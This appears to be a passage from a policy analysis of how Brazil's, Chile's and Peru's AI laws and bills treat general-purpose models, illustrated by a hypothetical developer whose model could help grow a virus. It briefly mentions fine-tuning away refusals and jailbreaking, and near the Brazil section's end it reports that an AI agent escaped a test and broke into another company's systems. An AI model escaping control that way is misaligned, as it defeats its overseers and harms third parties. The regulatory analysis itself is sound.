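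The June release has fewer practical safeguards. Article 30 covers open licences, so Boreal needs the same file as before if the free release counts as commercial. The ANPD would argue that it does, because the free model advertises the paid service. But Boreal can no longer see what users do or close their accounts, and a user with modest skills can train the model to stop refusing requests. Article 18 treats a company that distributes the altered version as a developer, because it has substantially modified the system. Article 1 exempts use by an individual working at home for private, non-commercial ends. Criminal law would still apply to whatever that person did with the virus.

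In July, a researcher shows Boreal that the refusals can be removed in an afternoon. Article 25 requires companies that learn, after release, of an unexpected and relevant risk to people's rights to immediately tell the sector's authority and others in the supply chain. Boreal could argue that this duty doesn't apply because the clause is in the section on impact assessments for high-risk systems, or because its own file already mentioned the risk, so it was not unexpected. Boreal also has no obvious sector regulator, but article 47 gives the ANPD full powers over economic activities that lack one.

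In August, criminals use the API to break into a water company and stop its pumps. If the ANPD has by then set a deadline and defined "serious incident", Boreal must report the attack under article 42, and the ANPD may order it to limit the damage. The ANPD might not be able to make Boreal, a Toronto company, obey. Boreal could suspend the API accounts involved and block similar requests. If the criminals had used the downloaded weights, Boreal might never have learned of the attack, and it could not have recalled the copies even if ordered to.

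## How were Brazil's rules on general-purpose systems negotiated, and where do they stand?

The rules on general-purpose systems in Brazil's Bill 2338 grew from one sentence in 2023 to a section of five articles in 2024. Five days before the Senate vote, they lost their only express duty to reduce risks. The bill has been in the Chamber of Deputies since March 2025. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a vote, and the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, did not appear to have published a text.

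### From one sentence to a section

A commission of jurists, chaired by Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva of the Superior Court of Justice, wrote the first draft and delivered it in December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the text as Bill 2338 in May 2023. That version required a preliminary assessment of every AI system before release. Its only sentence on general-purpose systems required suppliers to include in the assessment the purposes or applications they indicated for the system.

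The jurists treated a general-purpose system as an ordinary one with a longer list of uses. A supplier would have listed uses such as translation, programming and tutoring, and checked each against the list of high-risk uses. It would not have had to assess what else people could use the model to do. This approach was normal at the time. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and European legislators added one later.

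The Chamber of Deputies had already passed its own AI bill, Bill 21/2020, which set out principles and guidelines. A temporary Senate committee considered it together with Bill 2338 and six others. The committee's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, recommended passing Bill 2338 and setting the rest aside, so deputies are now considering a bill that replaced their own.

Gomes presented substitute texts on 7 and 18 June 2024 and revised them on 4 July, after three more days of hearings. The substitutes gave general-purpose and generative AI their own section. Millions of Brazilians were using chatbots by then, and the earlier text's single sentence about indicated purposes no longer seemed enough.

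### The November draft

The version of 28 November 2024 introduced the term "systemic risk". Gomes describes it as a filter for the additional obligations on general-purpose AI, which suggests that earlier drafts applied those obligations more widely. Since then, most of the section's requirements have depended on whether a developer finds systemic risk in its own product.

The same draft made the preliminary assessment voluntary for most systems but kept it mandatory for general-purpose ones. Senator Mecias de Jesus had wanted to delete the assessment. Gomes refused because it was important for classifying risks, but he accepted part of an amendment by Senator Mara Gabrilli that turned it from an obligation into a good practice.

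A less noticed change removed a criterion in earlier drafts that let regulators consider whether a system was in large-scale use when they added new uses to the high-risk list. Senator Izalci Lucas asked for the deletion, and Gomes agreed, on the ground that most AI systems are trained on large volumes of data and the criterion could therefore create a heavy regulatory burden. This reasoning appears to confuse the amount of training data with the extent of use. A hospital can train a model on millions of scans and use it in only one building. The deleted criterion was the bill's nearest equivalent to the EU rule that makes the number of users one of the grounds on which the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk.

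Gomes presented the November draft as friendlier to innovation, with more regulation after the fact and much less in advance. He also widened the exemption for testing and development, to reinforce that the bill mainly regulates the use of AI. The general-purpose section doesn't fit this approach well, because its requirements apply to the system itself, before commercial release. Several senators noticed this and tried to make the section consistent with the rest of the bill.

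### What senators tried to change

Most amendments concerning powerful models would have narrowed the bill. The table lists the main ones and the decisions Gomes reported in November and December 2024.

| Amendment | Senator | Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Alessandro Vieira | Extend article 30 to generative AI | Accepted |
| 15 and 16 | Alessandro Vieira | Spell out "API"; require technical documentation and intelligible instructions | Accepted in part |
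| 137 and 141 | Izalci Lucas | Take the design, development and adoption of AI out of the law's scope | Rejected: covering every phase was part of a delicate balance |
| 147 | Rogério Carvalho | Define AI as systems whose model is too complex to analyse | Rejected: the law would cover too little |
| 149 | Nelsinho Trad | Regulate interactive AI | Accepted in part: left to future studies |
| 156 and 160 | Carlos Portinho, Mecias de Jesus | Remove the ANPD's full powers over activities without a sector regulator | Accepted in part: the text now calls this a residual power |
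| 163, 164, 184 and 198 | Mecias de Jesus, Izalci Lucas, Laércio Oliveira | Limit the general-purpose duties to high-risk systems | Rejected: the duties already depend on systemic risk |
| 175, 181 and 196 | Mecias de Jesus, Izalci Lucas, Efraim Filho | Let a company change a system's purpose without becoming its developer | Rejected: a new purpose can change the level of risk |

Amendments 163, 164, 184 and 198 would have weakened the section most, by limiting its duties to high-risk systems. A developer could then have sold access to a very capable model without assessing it, and would have had duties only once somebody used it for hiring or credit. The high-risk rules cover those uses anyway, so the section would have added little.

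The sponsors had a point about proportionality, since article 29 requires even the developer of a small general-purpose system to carry out an assessment. Gomes replied that the text applies to systems with systemic risk. That is true of article 30, but articles 29 and 32 apply without any finding of systemic risk, as did article 31.

Vieira's amendments went the other way. Amendment 14 introduced the phrase "general-purpose and generative" in article 30, which is disputed because it uses "and" rather than "or".

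The amendments also show what senators were worried about. Of the 49 they filed between 28 November and the report of early December, twelve dealt with copyright. Five dealt directly with the general-purpose section, and all five would have weakened it. Gomes's summaries of the amendments do not mention biological weapons, loss of control or training compute, and nobody in the committee seems to have proposed a duty to test for dangerous capabilities.

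### The deletion of article 31

Article 31, which set out a duty to mitigate foreseeable risks of generative AI, was dropped because its wording included risks to the "integrity of information".

The opposition feared that a regulator could use it to control speech. In amendment 153, Senator Marcos Rogério asked to remove online platforms' systems from the high-risk list and the integrity of information from the criteria for adding to that list. He also asked to delete article 31 and the article that gives the ANPD its residual powers. In his December report, Gomes agreed only to take the platforms' systems off the list, saying that the earlier wording was too generic and that the law must never be used to restrict free expression. He defended the integrity of information as a concept that the United Nations, UNESCO and the G20 leaders had already discussed or adopted.

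On 5 December 2024, the day the committee voted, he gave up both the criterion and article 31 in a deal with the opposition.

The free-speech objection deserves to be taken seriously. The bill defines the integrity of information as the result of an information ecosystem that provides reliable, diverse and accurate information in good time, but reasonable people disagree about which political claims are reliable. Article 31 would have required developers to mitigate risks to information integrity and show the authorities evidence of their measures whenever asked in a formal proceeding. A cautious company would have made its chatbot refuse to discuss anything controversial, especially before an election. Gomes had tried to address the concern in November by redefining the term as a means of promoting free expression, but the new definition would not have stopped cautious companies from restricting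 their chatbots.

However, deleting the four words "a integridade da informação" (the integrity of information) from article 31 would have dealt with most of the problem. Developers would still have had to mitigate risks to the environment and to fundamental rights, which include life and health. The opposition might have answered that "fundamental rights" is broad enough to let a regulator police speech, but a sentence excluding lawful opinions from the duty could have met that objection. Instead, a dispute about political speech led to the removal of the clause most useful against a model that helps people make weapons, and there is no sign that either side wanted that result.

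The opposition did not get every change it wanted. Gomes rejected Rogério's amendment 154, which would have removed the integrity of information, free expression and the democratic process from article 42, on serious incidents. A company may therefore have to report a grave violation of the integrity of information after it happens, although the bill no longer requires the company to mitigate that risk beforehand.

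### Industry, rights groups, artists and the government

Business groups and technology companies have pressed for a law that regulates uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Their best argument is about the cost of compliance. Many Brazilian companies sell products built on foreign models, and the bill can treat them as developers. An American laboratory can spread the cost of documentation over customers in many countries, but a Brazilian start-up cannot. Regulators of banking and medicine also know their sectors better than a data protection agency does. But a banking regulator sees only what banks do with a model, so it would not check whether the model could help someone grow a virus. Of all the companies involved, only the model's developer is in a good position to test for that.

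Digital-rights groups focus on the people affected by a system's decisions. Someone who loses a benefit because of a faulty system needs an explanation and a human review, whether the system is a frontier model or a spreadsheet. These harms are already happening, whereas no AI-assisted epidemic has occurred. This emphasis on rights helps explain why the bill defines systemic risk by effects on fundamental rights. It also means that the groups most willing to support strict rules have asked mainly for better protection of vulnerable people and limits on surveillance. Data Privacy Brasil's 2025 proposals to deputies did not seek to change the definition of systemic risk.

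Artists and publishers want to be paid when developers train models on their work. They argue that they cannot negotiate a price or prove a breach if developers keep their training data secret. Article 30 helps them by requiring lawfully obtained data and a published summary. Technology companies reply that paying for training would make building models in Brazil expensive, and Rogério wanted to remove copyright from the bill because he considered it too complex for a general AI law. The dispute was still open in August 2026, when Congress's communication council discussed payment for journalists and other content producers, according to Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026).

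Copyright may help safety indirectly, because it has given article 30 a constituency that will notice if deputies delete it. It may also harm safety, because legislators have limited time and goodwill, and a bill that must settle payment for copyrighted works before it can pass will take longer to impose any requirements on frontier developers.

The federal government has supported regulation centred on a public authority. The argument for such an authority is that Brazilians will use foreign models whatever Congress does, and that without a competent authority the country will learn about dangerous incidents from the press. The government also wants investment in data centres. In the Senate, Gomes linked the bill's sustainability language to Brazil's hope of using clean energy to attract data centres.

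### Delay in the Chamber of Deputies

In May 2025 the Chamber set up a special committee, which does the work that several standing committees would otherwise share. Ribeiro, a deputy from Paraíba, became rapporteur. By October 2026 the Chamber had attached 37 other bills to Bill 2338, and Ribeiro has to consider them in the same report.

Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, wanted a committee vote by 9 June 2026 and a floor vote by the end of that month (PB Agora, *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho*, 2026). He dropped the plan on 9 June. Ribeiro's report was still unfinished (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*), and progress would depend on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026).

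Motta has a good reason to talk to the Senate first. Under the constitution, if deputies amend a bill that began in the Senate, it goes back there, and senators can accept or reject the changes but cannot write new ones. Without an agreement, the Chamber could spend months on a text only for senators to reject it and send their own version to the president. The rule also means that only the Chamber can still write changes into this bill, so senators cannot restore article 31 by themselves, even if they now regret deleting it.

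In July, Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections. The delay left companies without a general AI law but still subject to the Superior Electoral Court's strict requirements for the 2026 campaign, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The United States was also pressing Brazil over its digital rules, which gave deputies another reason for caution.

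Ribeiro's public remarks give few clues about the general-purpose section. At a conference in Lisbon in June, he argued for a "living law" on AI (PB Agora, *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA*, 2026). The phrase suggests a law that changes with the technology. For powerful models, that could mean letting the ANPD set a compute threshold and revise it every year, which would fill a gap. It could also mean moving the existing duties from the statute into regulations that may never be issued. Later that month, he asked Congress to prioritise a bill on data-centre investment but ruled out putting the incentives into the AI bill (Sobreira, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*, 2026). He was still rapporteur in late August, during the election campaign (PB Agora, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*, 2026).

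After the elections, deputies turned to other technology bills. In mid-November the Chamber was negotiating a proposal to give Cade, the competition authority, more power over large digital platforms, and Motta expected a vote the following week (Vilanova, 2026, *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana*). That bill would create obligations for companies of "systemic relevance". The term refers to market power and is unrelated to systemic risk in the AI bill, though one company could easily fall under both.

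On 2 December, Motta announced a three-week push to finish pending votes before the recess on 23 December. *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* (Grandi, 2026) lists the 2027 budget among the main priorities. The same day, the Chamber approved urgent treatment for 16 bills, including one on the taxation of data-centre services. Urgency lets a bill reach the floor without going through committee, so deputies could in theory still vote on Bill 2338 before Christmas. They would need a text from Ribeiro and an understanding with the Senate within days, and neither seems close.

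### The companion bill and the February bills

Even a quick vote on Bill 2338 would not resolve a constitutional problem with its provisions on the regulator. Under the constitution, only the president may propose laws that create federal executive bodies or give them new functions. A senator proposed Bill 2338, yet it puts the ANPD in charge of a new system of regulators and creates a permanent council and a committee of experts. Signing the bill would not fix the problem, because the Supreme Court has held that the president's signature does not validate a law that only the president could propose.

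The executive responded with Bill 6237/2025, which would set up the system of regulators on the president's own initiative but leaves the duties of AI developers to Bill 2338. If Congress passed only the executive's bill, Brazil would have an AI regulator with few AI rules to enforce. A company facing a fine could ask a court to strike down the authority's powers if only Bill 2338 passed.

Such a ruling would weaken the general-purpose section more than most others. Under the Senate text, the ANPD approves codes of practice for general-purpose systems, decides on waivers and acts as regulator where a sector has none. The health regulator would still oversee a hospital that buys a diagnostic system, but a company that sells access to a frontier model might have no regulator.

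Further bills followed in February 2026 on what their sponsors call high-impact systems. Whether such a law would cover frontier models depends on how it measures impact. A measure based on a model's capabilities or number of users would cover them even if nobody had named a risky use, while one based on the consequences of particular decisions would mostly duplicate the high-risk list. Deputies are waiting to vote on Ribeiro's report, so it is the most likely way for any of these ideas to become law.

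### After the legislature ends

New deputies take their seats on 1 February 2027. The Chamber archives many unfinished bills at the end of a legislature, but its rules exempt bills that came from the Senate or were proposed by another branch of government. Bill 2338 and Bill 6237 should therefore both survive.

The special committee will end with the legislature, as all temporary committees do. Whoever presides over the Chamber next year will have to set up another one or take the bill straight to the floor, and may choose a different rapporteur. If Ribeiro has not presented his report by then, a successor could use his draft, return to the Senate's version or start again. When the Senate voted in December 2024, no AI agent had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. One has since done so, and a deputy who wants to restore a duty to reduce risks can cite that incident.

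## Does Chile's bill reach general-purpose models?

Chile's AI bill has no rules specifically for general-purpose models. It classifies AI by its use, so the stricter duties would probably not apply to a frontier model until someone used it for a high-risk purpose. President Gabriel Boric's government sent the bill to Congress in May 2024 as bill 16821-19, the Chamber of Deputies passed a shorter version in 2025, and it is now in the Senate. On 4 December 2026, the government of José Antonio Kast, which took office in March, proposed replacing the whole text with a more permissive law that leaves penalties to other statutes.

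### Four levels of risk

The original text is in Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024), which also contains the government's explanation of it. Article 5 sorts the uses of AI systems into four levels:

- Unacceptable risk. Article 6 bans seven kinds of system, including those that manipulate people subliminally and harm their health, score them socially or build facial recognition databases from images on the internet.
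- High risk. These systems must meet seven rules on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logs, transparency, human supervision, and accuracy and cybersecurity.
- Limited risk. These systems interact with people and could mislead them in minor ways, so companies must try to make clear that a machine is answering.
- No evident risk. This covers everything else, and the bill sets no specific rules for it.

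Under the bill, companies would not need approval before releasing a system. Each company would compare its own product with the official lists, because the bill does not require any authority to classify individual products. If a high-risk system on the market broke the rules, the company responsible would have to immediately switch it off, withdraw it or recover it.

The science ministry would issue the lists of high-risk and limited-risk systems in a regulation within 12 months of the law's publication. A new technical council would propose the lists and update them at least every two years. The science minister would chair the council, whose 15 unpaid members would come from government, universities, industry and civil society. The high-risk rules would apply only to systems on the lists.

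Chile's new data protection agency would enforce the law. The maximum fine, for banned systems, would be 20,000 monthly tax units, or about $1.4 million. The unit is an amount in pesos that rises with inflation. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules would be at most half the maximum, and fines for breaking the transparency rule at most a quarter.

### Where models appear in the text

No article of the 2024 bill mentions general-purpose models, foundation models, generative AI or systemic risk. The government's explanation of the bill calls AI as a whole "una tecnología de propósito general" (a general-purpose technology), and gives this as a reason for Chile to develop and use it. It mentions generative AI only when describing China's rules. It also recounts the promises about outside testing that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies made to the US government in 2023. The drafters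 therefore knew that developers could test models for dangerous abilities, but they did not require it.

The bill comes closest to naming model developers in Article 3, which defines a "technology provider" as a supplier that works with a deployer to market and supply software, tools, or "modelos y datos previamente entrenados" (pre-trained models and data). OpenAI fits this definition when it sells a Chilean bank access to a model. But the bill only requires technology providers to help switch off or withdraw a high-risk system that breaks the rules, "cuando sea procedente" (where appropriate). It also leaves them off its list of "operators", the parties that bear most of the duties. A company that offers its own chatbot in Chile is an operator because it is the provider of a finished system.

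A principle in article 4 also requires operators to build and use systems that resist attempts by third parties to change their use or performance for illegal ends. A user who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon is arguably making such an attempt, so the principle could support a duty to train models to refuse. The principle would be hard to enforce, however, because article 24 lets the agency punish only breaches concerning the banned systems, the high-risk rules and the transparency rule.

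Article 31 would change copyright law to let anyone copy lawfully published works, without permission or payment, to analyse large amounts of language, sound or image data. The copying must not be a disguised way of exploiting the works. The government explained that this kind of analysis is part of training AI systems. The bill would require data governance for high-risk systems, but its only provision on training data for other systems is this copyright exception.

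### Classifying a model by its use

Boreal, the imaginary Canadian company whose language model can sometimes help a user grow a dangerous virus, would face fewer questions in Chile than in Brazil. Chile's bill would apply to Boreal if it sold Chilean businesses access to the model through an API. Article 2 covers foreign providers when people use a system's output in Chile, and a model that answers questions fits the bill's definition of an AI system.

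Boreal next has to determine its system's risk level. The bill defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, according to the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Boreal's documents describe an assistant for writing, programming and customer service. These uses are unlikely to be on a high-risk list. The assistant would probably count as limited risk because it interacts with people. Under article 12, Boreal would have to try to make sure that users know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It would not have to test what information about viruses the model can provide, record the results or report them to anyone.

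A recruitment firm in Santiago that builds a screening tool on Boreal's model would have more obligations. If the ministry lists recruitment as high-risk, the firm must meet all seven rules, and it will need information about the model that only Boreal has. Brazil's bill requires a developer that offers an API to cooperate with such customers. In Chile, the firm would have to negotiate for that information in its contract.

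Boreal's duties would shrink further if it published the model's weights under an open licence. Article 2 excludes open-source AI components unless a provider markets them or puts them into service as part of a high-risk system. The bill does not define "component", but a downloadable model probably is one, since other companies build it into their products. People harmed by the model could still sue for damages under article 28. The EU act and Brazil's bill are stricter on open models with systemic risk.

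The 2024 text can also be read more strictly. Article 7 makes a system high-risk if it presents a significant risk of harm to health or safety, among other things, and whether a risk is significant depends on the harm's severity, its probability and how many people it could reach. A model that could help start an epidemic might meet that test regardless of how it is advertised. Article 30 also has the ministry list "systems" rather than uses. The council could therefore have proposed listing general-purpose models above a certain level of capability, and its members from the defence ministry and the national cybersecurity agency might have wanted to.

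Boreal could challenge such a listing in court, because article 5 begins by classifying "los usos" (the uses). Even if Boreal lost, it would have lighter obligations than a systemic-risk provider has in Europe. The risk-management rule is about preventing failures and malfunctions, judged by the purpose the company declares, and a model that gives accurate instructions for growing a virus has not malfunctioned. The human-supervision rule is more useful because it extends to reasonably foreseeable misuse. But it requires that trained people be able to supervise the system, which would do little to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

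The bill's rules on incidents are also weak. Anyone "podrá" (may) report a serious incident, such as a death or a grave disruption of critical infrastructure, to the agency, but nobody has to. The agency would pass the report to the operator, which would have 72 hours from learning of the incident to notify the people affected. The agency can demand any information it needs from an operator, but unlike EU law, the bill does not list refusal as a punishable breach.

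### The earlier bill and the Chamber's changes

Deputies had filed their own proposal, bill 15869-19, in April 2023. The science ministry's handover report, *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, describes it as a long glossary followed by principles and prohibitions meant to control harm, with nothing to encourage AI development. The description does not distinguish advanced models from other AI. The ministry thought such a detailed and rigid scheme would cost start-ups too much. Congress merged the two bills, using the government's text as the basis, so what remains of the older one is mainly the record of its 24 hearings.

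The Chamber approved the merged bill in general on 4 August 2025, by 63 votes to 47 with 6 abstentions. The government's financial report had listed only one cost, the salary of a new head of department in the science ministry, and the Chamber's finance committee had doubted that this was enough. It recommended rejecting the article on spending, the only one it had to examine. The government later deleted that article, partly in the name of austerity, so that the debate could focus on the bill's substance. The deletion left open the committee's question about who would pay for enforcement.

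The Chamber's science committee finished reviewing more than 100 further amendments on 6 October 2025. Deputies then voted separately on several provisions and rejected some. The outgoing ministry was so unhappy with the result that it based its advice to its successors on the committee's version instead of the one the Chamber sent to the Senate.

*Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025) quotes several articles of the text that reached the Senate. The table compares them with the original.

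| Point | Government's text, May 2024 | Text sent to the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 31 permanent articles | 18 permanent articles |
| Test for high risk | Significant risk to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumer rights | Significant risk to fundamental rights |
| Meaning of "use" | No definition | Developing, testing, validating, distributing or selling a system, and any other activity of an operator |
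| Incidents | Events that cause serious harm or could have done so | Uses that actually cause harm, now including copyright violations |
| Technical council | Proposes the lists | None |

The narrower test for high risk may matter little for a model that threatens lives, because Chile's constitution protects the right to life. The new definition of incidents is a bigger loss. Suppose a chatbot gives someone workable instructions for a nerve agent, and the police find the instructions before the person makes any. This would have counted as a serious incident in 2024 because it could have led to deaths, but it would not fit the new definition. The new definition does cover more essential services, including those whose interruption would seriously damage the economy or national security.

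If the definition of "use" covers developing and testing a system, a determined regulator could argue that the law classifies the development of a frontier model as high-risk before the model has any customers. Deputies more likely wanted the duties for a hiring or medical system to begin while its developer was still building it.

The most important change for foreign developers may be to the bill's scope. According to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*, the bill before the Senate applies to Chilean companies and to foreign companies domiciled in Chile. If that summary is exact, the bill no longer covers a company like Boreal, which the 2024 text covered whenever people in Chile used its output. A related bill, which would require digital platforms to establish a domicile in Chile, went to the Chamber of Deputies' science committee in June 2026. CNC,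 a business association, includes it in its list of pending bills, *Movimientos de proyectos relevantes* (2026).

Chilean officials were aware of foundation models while the bill was in the Chamber. CCS's *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, a June 2025 presentation on the bill, lists them with chips and cloud services as infrastructure the region increasingly depends on. It treats the models as a threat to Chile's autonomy and development prospects, and does not discuss what they might help people do. Chile is developing rules on generative AI in a separate bill against deepfakes, which the Chamber approved in general in July 2026 with 128 votes in favour. According to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026), that bill would create a right to "digital integrity" and put requirements on platforms and content creators.

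### Should Chile regulate uses or the building of models?

The most thorough criticism of the bill begins with general-purpose models. Legal scholars Amunátegui and Aránguiz and mathematician Jara wrote it for the Centro de Políticas Públicas UC, a policy centre at Chile's Catholic University. They consider the bill well intended but say it ignores "la realidad técnica de los modelos fundacionales" (the technical reality of foundation models). They expect it to create uncertainty that discourages local investment without protecting anyone's rights.

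They object first to a single law for AI, which they compare to a framework law for electricity or mathematics. A chatbot that answers customers raises questions of consumer law, while one that assists a surgeon raises questions of medical liability. A general law on top of the existing ones would add costs and leave regulators unsure who was in charge. They would rather amend the laws for each sector, starting with consumer relations, motor vehicles and medical devices. Public bodies would need an audit before using an AI system to decide who gets benefits.

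Their second objection is to the risk categories, which they think cannot work for models with many functions and unforeseeable uses. Amunátegui and colleagues would drop the categories, along with the fines attached to them, and set minimum legal standards for building and training any AI model, whatever its later use. The standards would include:

- a duty to provide information;
- reasonable traceability, so that others can reconstruct how the developer built the model;
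- tests and controls in proportion to how foreseeable the harm is;
- different degrees of care for developers, suppliers, integrators and users.

If a model caused damage, a civil court would decide who had failed to take proper care. The court would presume that a company had taken proper care if it was certified as complying with an international standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI risk framework of the US standards institute NIST.

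The analysis proposes legal standards for models, which is hard to reconcile with its endorsement of the advice to focus on applications because models are not dangerous in themselves. But the second proposal is the better one for frontier risks. Unlike anything in the bill, a duty to test in proportion to foreseeable harm would apply to Boreal directly, even if no customer had a high-risk use in mind.

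The plan's main weakness is that it relies on lawsuits after the harm. This can work for a faulty medical device, where the patient knows about the injury and the manufacturer can pay. After an epidemic, victims would struggle to prove which model had contributed, and no company could compensate them all. The presumption of diligence makes this worse, because a developer could have the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still sell a dangerous model. The standard covers how an organisation manages its AI work and doesn't limit what a model may help users do. Chile could fix this by requiring specific tests for dangerous capabilities before a company gets the presumption, though somebody would have to choose the tests.

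The case for keeping the bill's risk categories is strongest for ordinary harms. The science ministry argued in its handover report that rules based on risk level are proportionate, let companies know in advance what they may do and reveal problems before they reach court. Chilean products would also be easier to sell in markets with similar rules. The ministry could add that the bill requires no prior authorisation, so it would create less bureaucracy than its critics suggest. A regulator can also act where nobody has a good reason to sue. Amunátegui and colleagues themselves describe digital harms that are tiny for each person but large in total, and note that the people affected usually lack standing to sue.

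The critics are right that the categories fit general-purpose models badly, but Chile could solve this without abolishing them by adding a chapter on models, as the EU did. The UC analysis criticizes the EU act for applying the same rules to models of very different kinds, which is not quite fair, because the EU's chapter has two tiers. Chile's chapter could be short, covering only models above a threshold and requiring their developers to submit the safety documents they already prepare for the EU or California. This would cost Chilean start-ups almost nothing.

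### The Kast government's substitute

The Senate's Committee on Future Challenges was still studying the bill in June 2026, and by late August the new government had decided to replace it. T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reports that Ximena Lincolao, the science minister, called Boric's bill "incongruente" (incongruous) and criticised its European emphasis on prevention and prohibitions. The government preferred the examples of the United States and Singapore, which it thought encouraged investment and innovation. But the American example leaves open how to treat frontier models, since California already regulates their developers and Congress is considering stricter bills.

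Experts warned that the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected (Corvalán, *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley*, 2026). Lincolao rejected the idea that Chile must choose between innovation and safety. In October she was preparing a text without risk categories that would enable development, testing and experimentation "en todos sus niveles" (at every level) (Cooperativa, *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA*, 2026). She is right that the two aims are often compatible. For example, requiring a few foreign companies to test their largest models would not stop anyone in Chile from experimenting.

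The finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that manages relations with Congress then raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to her draft, as Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported on 4 November. One dispute was over a tax break that would have let technology firms write off the full cost of their investments immediately.

When the draft the committee had been waiting for did not arrive, the five senators unanimously approved the idea of legislating on the basis of the existing bill, without committing to any particular article. This made the bill ready for a vote on the Senate floor. The senators provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments, and the government filed its substitute that day.

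*Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) describes the substitute as a framework law that would allow people to develop, use and adopt AI without prior authorisation. It concentrates on the state's own role. Lincolao said that it enshrines the freedom to innovate, but Boric's bill did not require prior authorisation either. The important change is that the substitute leaves penalties to sectoral and general laws, whereas Boric's bill had its own fines and named an agency to impose them.

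This follows the first half of the UC proposal, regulation by sector. As in Brazil, a regulator of one sector would have little reason to check a frontier model's capabilities before its release. The substitute could reach a model's developer if it also contains something like the proposal's second half, common standards for building models. It might also do so through its focus on the state, since ministries that buy access to a model could demand the developer's test results as a condition of the contract.

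The government has left the use of copyrighted works and the tax incentives for later debate, but copyright is already disputed in a separate economic reform. In July, the finance minister, Jorge Quiroz, promised a third version of that reform's article on AI and intellectual property, while members of the Senate's finance committee doubted that the article belonged there, according to El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026).

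If senators reject the substitute and keep the 2024 enforcement scheme, they will depend on an agency that is not yet at full strength. In October 2026, a Senate committee approved in general a bill to delay the new data protection law by a year, to December 2027, and to enlarge the agency's governing council from three members to five. Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) explains that the extra year would give companies and public bodies time to adapt and the agency time to write its rules. The agency would find it hard to oversee AI developers while still drafting its first data protection rules.

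The deputies must also vote on the substitute, because any text that the Senate amends goes back to the Chamber. The Chamber passed a bill based on risk levels in 2025 but has had new members since March 2026. If the deputies reject the Senate's changes, a committee of both chambers will have to negotiate a compromise.

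## What do the AI laws in force in Peru and El Salvador say about general-purpose models?

Peru and El Salvador already have AI laws in force, while Brazil and Chile are still debating their bills. Neither law requires developers of general-purpose models to test them for dangerous abilities. Peru's rules do not mention such models. El Salvador's law mentions them mainly to exempt their developers from registration. A separate clause protects registered developers who have taken reasonable care from liability for misuse by others.

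### Peru's law and its regulation

Peru's Law 31814, Congreso de la República's *Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023), has only five articles and a list of principles. It makes a secretariat in the prime minister's office responsible for AI and contains no penalties. It uses the term "general-purpose" to describe AI technology as a whole, not a type of model.

The law gave the government 90 working days to write a regulation. The government published it on 9 September 2025, almost two years late, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Osterling's *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). CELE, a research centre at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, notes that this regulation contains the most important and detailed rules.

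Peru's regulation, *Decreto Supremo Nº 115-2025-PCM* (Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros, 2025), defines neither general-purpose nor generative AI and sets no threshold for advanced models. It does cover chatbots, because its definition of an AI-based system includes systems that generate content. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, programs or trains a system, and a deployer ("implementador") as anyone who builds one into a productive or operational process.

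These definitions do not exclude foreign companies. But the regulation applies to private organisations that belong to Peru's National Digital Transformation System, and it does not say whether a company with no office in Peru belongs. An American developer could therefore dispute that it has any duties in Peru. The EU act settles this question by covering any provider that places a model on the EU market.

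### Prohibited and high-risk uses in Peru

The regulation sorts uses into three classes, which Hiperderecho's *IA en el Peru Reglamento listo datos pendientes* (2025), an analysis by a Peruvian digital-rights group, sets out: prohibited, high-risk and, for everything else, "acceptable" risk. Article 23 prohibits systems intended to:

- manipulate people's decisions through deception or by exploiting their vulnerabilities;
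- create autonomous lethal capacity in civilian life;
- carry out mass surveillance that has no legal basis or a disproportionate effect on rights;
- infer traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data, or score people in ways that lead to discrimination;
- identify people biometrically in public in real time to categorise them, with exceptions for investigating many serious crimes;
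- predict that someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality.

A general assistant is not intended for any of these purposes. Article 22 describes the prohibited class more broadly, as any use with an irreversible, significant and negative impact on fundamental rights or well-being. Using a chatbot to start an epidemic would clearly qualify. But the same article puts every system outside the two lists in the acceptable class, so Boreal, the imaginary Canadian developer, would argue that its assistant belongs there. The secretariat could settle the point because it can issue binding interpretations of AI rules.

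The high-risk list includes the management of critical infrastructure, hiring, credit scoring, medical diagnosis, access to social programmes and the assessment of schoolchildren. It ends with a general category for uses that endanger life, physical safety or fundamental rights and are either likely to cause discrimination or very complex for humans to supervise. An AI agent that works continuously for hours on a power company's network could fit that description. This category is the closest the regulation comes to dealing with loss of control, although whether it applies still depends on how somebody uses the agent.

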